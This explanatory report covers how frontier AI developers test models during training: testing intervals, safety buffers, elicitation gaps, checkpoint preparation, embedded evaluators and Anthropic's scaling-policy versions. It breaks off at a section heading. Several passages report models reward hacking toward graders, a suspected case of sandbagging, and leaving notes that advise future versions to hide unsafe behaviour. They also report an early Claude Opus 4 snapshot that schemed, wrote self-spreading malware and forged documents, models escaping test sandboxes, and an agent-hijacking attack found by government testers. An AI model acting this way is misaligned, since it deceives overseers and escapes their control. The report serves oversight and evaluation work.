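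A company that stopped pretraining just below GPT-4's score could still have built something close to GPT-5.2 with later training. Pachocki could reply that GPT-5.2's abilities were already latent in GPT-4's pretraining. Even if that is true, someone setting a limit in 2023 would have had to guess which abilities three years of later training would draw out.

Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest score a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not score zero. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 then removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third. If the floor is 0.30, the second fall removes only 13%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a developer that tests after every drop of 0.05 would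 see ability grow more between tests as the score approaches the floor, but couldn't say how much more.

### Benchmarks and task horizons

Levels can instead be measured by what models can do. One way is to use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a score. Benchmarks are easy to run at a checkpoint once the model can follow instructions, but they saturate quickly, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) describes. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. High scores may also mean little in practice. By 2018, language models had beaten humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

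An index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models tested on old benchmarks can be compared with models tested on new ones. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B link all three tests, and a statistical model can estimate each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

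The order depends on the subject, though. Epoch AI gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone worried about hacking would care more about the software engineering scores, yet the overall score ranks Astra higher. The index is also a poor guide to how useful a model is in absolute terms. According to its *Publications* page, Epoch AI tried six models in November on real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for employees.

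METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a human expert needs for a task. Its researchers combined three sets of software and research tasks, ranging from steps that take a person a second to problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model that does nearly all five-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones has a horizon of one hour.

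This scale, too, can no longer measure the most capable models precisely. METR's figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about 3.5 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

This is a serious limitation for testing in steps. Suppose a developer has promised to run a full test every time its model's horizon doubles. If the horizon goes from 20 hours to 40 and then to 80, the developer cannot reliably detect either doubling with METR's current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay experts to complete them, and timing even one expert on a two-week task is expensive.

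### Threshold-specific tests

Tests written for a particular capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level for biological weapons, are the most directly relevant to a scaling policy, because their results determine what the developer must do. But the result is usually a level rather than a position on a scale, so a developer may learn that its model is below High without learning whether it will reach High next month or next year.

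Models have now reached the top of one of these scales. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports from OpenAI's published test results that the company placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026. OpenAI's policy has no level above Critical, so a successor that was better at hacking would get the same grade. Both models are at High, one level below Critical, in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement.

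The biology results also show that such tests can be hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than earlier models on the High-level tests but slightly higher on the Critical-level tests. The lower scores may be noise or a side effect of a change in training. Mowshowitz worries that the model may instead have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly, because it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He has no direct evidence that this happened.

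Log-perplexity is probably less exposed to this problem. Testers read the probabilities directly from a base model that has learned only to predict text, and they don't need it to perform a task as well as it can. It is therefore natural to use compute or log-perplexity to decide when to test, and threshold-specific tests to decide whether training may continue. The tests would still miss the unforeseen abilities that Pachocki expects.

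## How far apart should the tests be?

A developer that measures growth in effective compute must choose how much growth to allow between full tests. Three leading companies published different figures in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI chose a twofold increase, Anthropic a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold increase. All three have since changed their rules, but the early figures are simple enough to show what a testing interval has to achieve.

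### The reasons for 2×, 4× and 6×

Anthropic (2023) published the earliest of these rules in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The fourfold rule applied even in the middle of a training run. The company would also test every three months (later six) to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic left gaps between tests because serious tests are slow and half-trained models take extra effort to evaluate. The tests are slow because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first. To avoid passing a danger level between tests, Anthropic aimed for a 6× safety buffer, so the warning should come when the model has about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while they ran.

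Developers create the buffer by lowering the pass mark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and that passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Developers have to judge whether that pass mark is 6× below the danger level, because nobody has trained a model at that level for comparison.

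In the 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also set the buffer at 6×. By its rough estimate, a 6× step makes a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common practice of enlarging the model and its training data together, since compute grows sixfold if each grows about 2.45-fold.

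OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The draft gave no figure for a buffer. OpenAI planned instead to forecast when a model would become dangerous and have its security ready by then. This can serve the same purpose as a buffer, but only if the forecast is right. In one of the draft's hypothetical scenarios, a new prompting technique leads staff to forecast that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, so OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards.

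None of the three companies explained why it chose its exact number. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, preferred OpenAI's 2×. Citing research by Olsson and colleagues, it wrote that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over about a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI thought another ability might emerge over an increase of 3× or less, in which case testing every 4× could be unsafe.

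An ability that emerges over 5× could appear entirely between two tests spaced 6× apart. With 4× spacing, at least one test falls during the change, though it may come too early to show much. With 2× spacing, at least two do. If an ability emerges over 3×, tests spaced 4× apart can miss the whole change, but 2× spacing still guarantees at least one test during it. However, SaferAI's evidence comes from a single ability that isn't dangerous in itself, and the 3× figure is conjecture.

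### The last stretch of a run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days at constant speed, and the finished model will have 16 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 6.25. It reaches 2× that amount on day 12.5, 4× on day 25, 8× on day 50 and 16× on day 100.

| Interval | Days on which tests start | Training after the last mid-run test |
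|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 | 50 days |
| 4× | 25 and 100 | 75 days |
| 6× | 37.5 | 62.5 days |

Under the 4× rule, three-quarters of the computation happens between the last two tests, and even under the 2× rule, half does. The 6× rule requires no test at the end of the run, because the next one would come at 36×, so only a three-month rule or a release test would cover the finished model. A developer that wanted a test within the last ten days would need an interval of about 1.1×, or about 26 tests over the run.

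If ability depends on multiples of compute, the model gains as much between days 12.5 and 25 as in the last 50 days, so the long final stretch is less alarming than it looks. But the risk of theft and the bill for the chips both build up by the day. A developer that learns after day 100 that its model became dangerous on day 60 has held a dangerous model for 40 days without the right security, and has used 40% of the run's compute on training it should have stopped.

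The slower proportional growth late in a run also means that test results are less out of date when they arrive. Suppose a full test takes 14 days and training continues meanwhile. If the test starts on day 12.5, the result arrives on day 26.5, when the model has been trained with 2.12 times as much compute as the tested checkpoint and the next test has already begun. If the test starts on day 50, the model has been trained with only 1.28 times as much compute as the checkpoint when the result arrives.

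### How large does the buffer have to be?

The companies did not publish a formula for the size of the buffer, but simple arithmetic gives one. It uses four quantities, each expressed as a multiple of effective compute:

- *r* is the interval between tests.
- *d* is the model's growth while a test is running.
- *e* is the shortfall in elicitation. If *e* is 2, testers get no more out of the model than perfect elicitation would get out of one with half the compute.
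- *b* is the safety buffer.

If ability rises steadily with effective compute, the developer can rule out an unnoticed crossing of the danger level only if:

*r* × *d* × *e* ≤ *b*

To see why, suppose the danger level is 120 units of effective compute. With a buffer of 6, the warning should come at 20 units. If the elicitation shortfall is 1.2, the model does not show warning signs until 24 units. In the worst case, the developer tests the model just before that point, finds nothing, and does not test again until effective compute has quadrupled to 96 units. If it grows by another factor of 1.25 during the second test, it reaches 120 units just as the warning arrives. Since 4 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 6, these factors use up the whole buffer and leave no room for further delay or error.

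With Anthropic's figures of *r* = 4 and *b* = 6, *d* × *e* may not exceed 1.5. In the 100-day run, a 14-day test that starts on day 25 exceeds this limit because the model grows 1.56-fold before the result arrives. A seven-day test would lower *d* to 1.28 and allow an elicitation shortfall of up to 1.17. If the developer paused training during the test, *d* would be 1 and the elicitation shortfall could be as high as 1.5.

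Google DeepMind's interval and buffer were equal, so *d* × *e* must not exceed 1. That requires a pause during every test and perfect elicitation. More generous readings are possible. The company wanted to be confident that its tests would trigger in time, so it may have meant to design them to allow for weak elicitation. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the 6× buffer as a minimum. But a buffer of exactly 6× would still leave no room for growth during a test.

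With a 6× buffer, OpenAI's 2× interval would allow *d* × *e* to reach 3. OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer, so nobody outside the company could check whether its rule met the condition.

### How much can testers miss?

An allowance of 1.5 is small compared with published estimates of what post-training can add. Davidson and colleagues measured this as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20×, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining.

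Most of the techniques studied gave gains above 5×, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9× on many benchmarks and needed no extra training. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26× on maths problems, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised this research for policymakers as a gain of roughly 5× for less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

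The individual figures are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have chosen benchmarks that made their techniques look good. A gain can also be high because extra compute hardly helps on a particular test. One estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of these estimates look implausibly high. Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply in full. Still, even if the typical estimate is several times too high, the true gain would be comparable to the whole allowance.

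Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared models before and after training to reason at length, and also estimated a large gain, about 10× with a range from 1× to 100×. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of this came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed almost no improvement.

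The gap also depends on what testers are measuring. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that pretrained models come close to post-trained ones on knowledge-heavy tests but fall far short on mathematical reasoning and following instructions. So a virology quiz might be fairly accurate on a pretrained checkpoint, while a hacking test, which takes many steps of reasoning, could badly underestimate what the same weights can do.

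Only the gains that testers miss count toward *e*. If testers use the same fine-tuning, tools and reasoning training that a thief would, the test result already includes those gains. On these estimates, a single omission can greatly increase the buffer a developer needs. If testers miss a technique worth 5×, a developer with a 4× interval needs a buffer of 20×, even if it pauses training during the test. If they miss one worth 10×, it needs 40×.

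Even excellent testers can't use a technique that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates the gain at about 9× on a set of hard science questions. A test of GPT-4o run before reasoning training existed would have missed that gain. In 2023, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by counting a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost could make it dangerous, but it considered only techniques known at the time.

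Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored customers and stopped risky enhancements, but these measures wouldn't work on stolen weights. It is also unclear how much to add to the buffer for future techniques. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast such gains grow and concluded that there was too little data. They recommended experiments that measure dangerous abilities directly.

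### From compute to calendar time

How often a developer has to test depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, tests spaced a factor of *r* apart in effective compute will be 12 × ln *r* / ln *g* months apart.

Multiplying the fivefold yearly growth in raw compute by yearly efficiency gains of 3×, 16× and 60× gives combined growth of 15×, 80× and 300× a year. The 3× is an older estimate from pretraining data up to 2023, while 16× and 60× are the ends of MIRI's range, which includes post-training. The 80× and 300× rates may be too high for deciding how far apart tests should be, because MIRI measured how quickly models using less compute catch up with abilities that other models already have.

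| Growth in effective compute per year | 2× interval | 4× interval | 6× interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15× | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 80× | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 300× | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |

These are averages over several models. Growth comes in bursts, and the model in the 100-day run passes through two 4× intervals in less than 94 days.

If progress doubles in speed, so that a year's growth takes six months, every interval in the table lasts half as long. At the slowest rate, the 4× interval shrinks from 6.1 months to 3.1. A rule based on compute adjusts to this automatically, but a rule based on the calendar allows more growth between tests. In three months, effective compute roughly doubles at the slowest rate and grows 3.9-fold at twice that speed.

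Testers don't automatically speed up when training does. If the same training run takes 50 days instead of 100, the model reaches 4× on day 12.5. It then grows 2.12-fold during a 14-day test, compared with 1.56-fold in the slower run. With a 4× interval and perfect elicitation, the developer needs a buffer of 8.5× unless it pauses training for the test.

Even a well-chosen compute interval may not suit RL training. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes research in which a model's reward during RL followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, with small gains at first, then a sharp rise, then a plateau. The whole rise could happen between two evenly spaced tests. A developer could track the reward every day and start a full test when the curve steepens. But the reward only measures success at the training tasks, so a dangerous ability could still grow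 without visibly changing the reward.

### The price of closer tests

If the developer in the 100-day example pauses for 14 days at each mid-run test, the 4× rule adds two weeks to the run and the 2× rule adds six. But under the 2× rule, a developer with a 6× buffer can tolerate an elicitation shortfall of 3 instead of 1.5.

The developer could get the same protection by keeping the 4× interval and doubling the buffer to 12×. This needs no extra tests, but the warning comes at a twelfth of the dangerous level of compute. If compute grows 15× a year, that is about three months earlier on average. The developer has to pay for stronger security sooner or stop sooner, and more of the warnings will be about models that are still far from dangerous.

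Developers can improve coverage with less work by running simple tests first. Anthropic planned to start with tests such as multiple-choice questions and move on to ones that take more work only if the model did well. This saves the most effort when a model is far from dangerous, but it fails if the simple tests miss a dangerous ability.

A developer can also schedule more tests where it expects dangerous capabilities to appear. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommended studying smaller experimental models before a large run to forecast its results. If the forecast put the danger level between 8× and 16×, the developer in the example could skip the test on day 12.5 and add tests at 10×, 12× and 14×, on days 62.5, 75 and 87.5. It should still keep some regular tests in case the forecast is wrong.

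Waiting until somebody notices a jump in capability is riskier, because by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards staff have prepared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one later framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, for relying partly on this approach and for mentioning a safety buffer without describing it.

More tests can do harm if the developer responds to them badly. SaferAI warns against repeatedly restarting from the last checkpoint with slightly different data until the model no longer triggers a warning. The developer might end up selecting a model that does worse in tests than in real use, or one that is just below the limit in every dangerous skill. Each extra test gives the developer another chance to retry in this way, so a 2× rule needs stricter limits on retries than a 4× rule.

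Of the two early rules with a stated buffer, Anthropic's was better designed because it left some room for delay and error. With tests that take two weeks, though, it should have required a pause early in a run like the one in the example. A 2× interval would have been safer still, and worth the four extra weeks if a stolen model could do catastrophic harm. But closer tests cannot make up for poor elicitation. With a 6× buffer, even a developer that tested continuously and got instant results would cross the danger level without warning if its testers missed a technique worth 10×.

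## How is a model tested before its training is finished?

A checkpoint saved in the middle of pretraining is not well suited to a hacking test. It follows instructions poorly, and it performs worse than it would if the developer properly ended the run at that point. Testers therefore first have to turn a copy of it into something like a finished model.

### Preparing the checkpoint

The developer should decide in advance which checkpoint to test, for example the first one saved after training reaches a set amount of effective compute. Scores vary a little from one checkpoint to the next, so staff who chose after seeing the results could pick the weakest checkpoint.

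Developers must then correct for the training schedule. At each step of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on a small batch of data, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Developers keep the rate high for much of the run to make faster progress, then lower it towards zero at the end. At a high rate, the weights keep overshooting their best values, in directions that depend on the random contents of each batch. In a simple mathematical model with one weight and some noise in every step, the error caused by overshooting is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 90% of that error. Large networks don't follow this model exactly, but their error also drops quickly when the rate is lowered.

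To test an unfinished model, the developer copies a checkpoint and trains the copy a little longer while lowering its learning rate. The main run continues from the original weights at the high rate, because lowering the rate there would slow its progress. The copy, called a side branch, shows how good the model would be if the developer stopped the main run at that point, and what a thief with enough chips could make from the stolen checkpoint.

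The branch takes time and chips. Suppose a developer with a 100-day run saves a checkpoint on day 25 and gives the branch a tenth as much training as the model has had so far. This occupies all the chips for two and a half days while the main run waits. If fine-tuning then takes five days on spare chips and the full test takes 14 days, the result arrives on day 46.5. By then the live model has had 1.76 times as much training as the checkpoint, compared with 1.56 times if the test had started immediately. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints cancels out some of the overshooting, so it approximates the branch with less compute.

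Testers next fine-tune the branch on examples of good responses to instructions and of tool use, such as typing a command and reading the output before typing the next one. As OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many older evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Ideally the branch would also get all the RL training planned for the finished product, but that could take weeks. A developer short on time can use a shorter version, but the test will miss whatever the full version adds.

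A pretrained checkpoint has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so testers mainly have to avoid teaching it to refuse. But a checkpoint from later in training may need its refusals removed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, also allows testers to train the model to attempt harmful tasks and to let several copies work together. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 include an intention to bring out a model's full abilities.

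Outside testers usually depend on the developer to supply a model that doesn't refuse requests. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, versions of its models with some protections lifted.

Testers can't easily tell when they have tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability. Anthropic noted in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit such an ability from training the model to have it. If testers put a model through thousands of hacking exercises and it then passes a hacking test, the exercises may have taught it the skill. A reasonable limit is the effort that a well-funded thief could put into a stolen model.

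### From quick tests to a decision

METR's template begins with inexpensive benchmarks, for which the developer sets limits well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological lab protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and GPT-4o scores 20%. The template leaves the limit blank, but a limit of 15%, for example, would trigger full tests before a model matched GPT-4o. Reaching the limit on any one benchmark is enough to trigger them, because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger. The template is meant for developers behind the frontier. A leading company's new model would probably exceed such limits early in training, so the company needs harder quick tests.

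The slower tests take several forms, which Anthropic compared after its first months of using them. In human trials, some participants work with the model and others with only a search engine, and the results mean little without enough participants and a good expert baseline. In automated task tests, the model works alone in a simulated environment. Building and isolating that environment takes a lot of engineering, and the isolation can fail. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests at two outside partners. Experts can also probe the model freely and read transcripts of its work. This is less rigorous, but they may find something that nobody designed a test for.

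Testers mostly try to show that a model cannot do something. Under METR's template, developers choose tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, and gather strong evidence that their model fails at them even with good elicitation. For example, a model that can't find a known flaw in a small program probably can't break into a power company. Success at the small task is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out the attack, since the other steps may be harder. But the developer can then no longer rule out the danger, and the template requires it to put the safeguards in place or halt.

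This method stops working once models succeed at all the easier tasks. METR (2026) describes an example in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to determine what the model could do. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

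The last step is to decide how much further training may go. Under METR's template, the developer writes a safety case before each large increase, using the test results and scaling laws (fitted curves that predict performance from training compute). The safety case states how much more training would be safe with the present safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve it. The developer must also halt if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough. Early in a run, training compute can more than double in that time. If the tests begin on day 25, for example, it will have more than doubled by day 53, unless the previous safety case set a lower ceiling.

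Anthropic tried to decide in advance which test results would count as an intolerable risk, so that commercial pressure could not lead staff to relax the standard later. It accepted that limits chosen this way might be somewhat crude or arbitrary.

### Checkpoints from RL training

A checkpoint from RL training is easier to prepare because it usually follows instructions and uses tools already. A side branch also matters less if the developer trains at a low, steady learning rate. But the scores can be harder to interpret. If the RL tasks resemble the test, the model may do well because it has practiced similar tasks, and then do worse on an unfamiliar network.

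RL can also change what a model tends to do, because the model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the user wants. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as RL progressed. Researchers need several checkpoints to see a trend like this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

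OpenAI monitors the training run and also tests saved copies of the model. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says its researchers track signs of misalignment across RL training steps, investigate how the training contributes to them, and use the results when deciding whether to continue or change the run.

During RL a model runs code and uses tools long before testers have finished with any checkpoint, so harm could occur in training itself. OpenAI's guidelines for frontier RL runs therefore require a safety case before a run starts or continues. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The safety case must cover the training methods, the sandbox that contains the model and the monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. The reviewers include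 a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

### Tests of real checkpoints

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic had finished training it. Anthropic reported the results in its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The snapshot schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it publicly or internally. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo used extreme scenarios and thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic said that the snapshot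 was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely fixed this fault by the time of release.

The test examined the model's behaviour more than its abilities, and Apollo warned Anthropic while the company could still change the model. But Apollo's advice applied only to the snapshot, so the repaired model needed its own tests.

In 2026, the UK's AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. The success rate apparently doubled between checkpoints with the same model name, so a test report needs to identify the exact checkpoint.

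Ten runs are too few to confirm the improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both checkpoints were probably late versions of the model, in which case the results don't show how early in training the ability appeared.

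OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. OpenAI also gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. But "early" may only mean some time before launch, and such a checkpoint could have finished pretraining long before.

Other tests depend less on release dates, or come after release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used models that developers shared with METR, along with public ones. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, and the repeats could cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's capability tests of November 2026, which used public models.

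| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Early snapshot, before the end of training |
| Outside testers on o3, 2025 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates |
| Outside testers on GPT-5, 2025 | Early checkpoints |
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Two checkpoints, probably both late |
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Models shared by developers, and public models |
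| METR's capability tests, November 2026 | Public models |

A developer also needs some test results before its staff use a model widely. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version to wide internal use. A day is long enough for automated tests but not for expert trials that take weeks. The mandatory evaluation OpenAI introduced for Astra serves a similar purpose to Anthropic's review.

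A model still needs testing after it passes such a review. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not revealed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. It then let staff use the model again, still with limits.

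### Who runs the tests?

A developer's own staff are best placed to test an unfinished model because they have the weights and training records and don't need to negotiate for access. But their employer also wants to release the model. Anthropic tried to counter this with its Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own evaluations. The team raised the concern that tests of Claude 3 Opus may not have drawn out the model's full capabilities, and Anthropic shared the team's comments with the board. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's nonprofit control, though few details are public.

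Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time.

But many outside testers get little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually had six. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.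 Outside testers also depend on the company's goodwill for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to limit either.

### What came of the September 2026 pledge?

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company, are supposed to have more time and better access, ideally similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

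Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

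By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can explain what it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

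Six people is a small team for a company that size. Quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come mainly from the company's post, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

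| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, in training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
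| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment comes closest to the testing that graded development needs. Its researchers can sample checkpoints from the RL run and set their own priorities within it. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints and see records of RL training, including rewards and available reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

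The assessors still have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. thezvi adds that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

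By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge, though it had given only one small team that level of access. OpenAI had not yet kept its own pledge, but its pilots let outsiders examine checkpoints and training records they seldom see. OpenAI's RL guidelines give vetoes only to its own executives, so a warning from METR or Apollo would stop a run only if an executive acted on it.

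## What does Anthropic's policy require during training?

Anthropic's policy used to set a schedule for testing unfinished models, but the current version does not. Anthropic could now complete a training run without testing the model and still comply, as long as nobody used the model before the run ended.

The company has published nine versions since September 2023. The large changes came in October 2024 and February 2026.

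| Version | In force from | When Anthropic must test or report | When it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Full test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, including mid-run, and every three months | Whenever its safeguards fall short |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Full test after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Whenever its safeguards fall short |
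| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much riskier models | Only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |

### Scheduled tests

The early versions required testing at intervals and made further training conditional on safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment covered training as well as deployment. If a run was heading for a capability threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had promised to stop the run, rather than only withhold the finished model from customers.

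Version 2.0 kept the fourfold compute trigger but lengthened the time-based trigger from three months to six. It also introduced a preliminary assessment, a quicker check of whether a model had moved far enough beyond the last fully tested one to need a comprehensive assessment. A model that had gained 3× in effective compute and four months of fine-tuning improvements since its last full test would have needed another under version 1.0 but not under version 2.0.

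Anthropic said the three-month rule had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below each threshold. Anthropic also dropped the 6× safety buffer because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed the thresholds and the security standard but left this schedule alone.

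### The lapses of the first year

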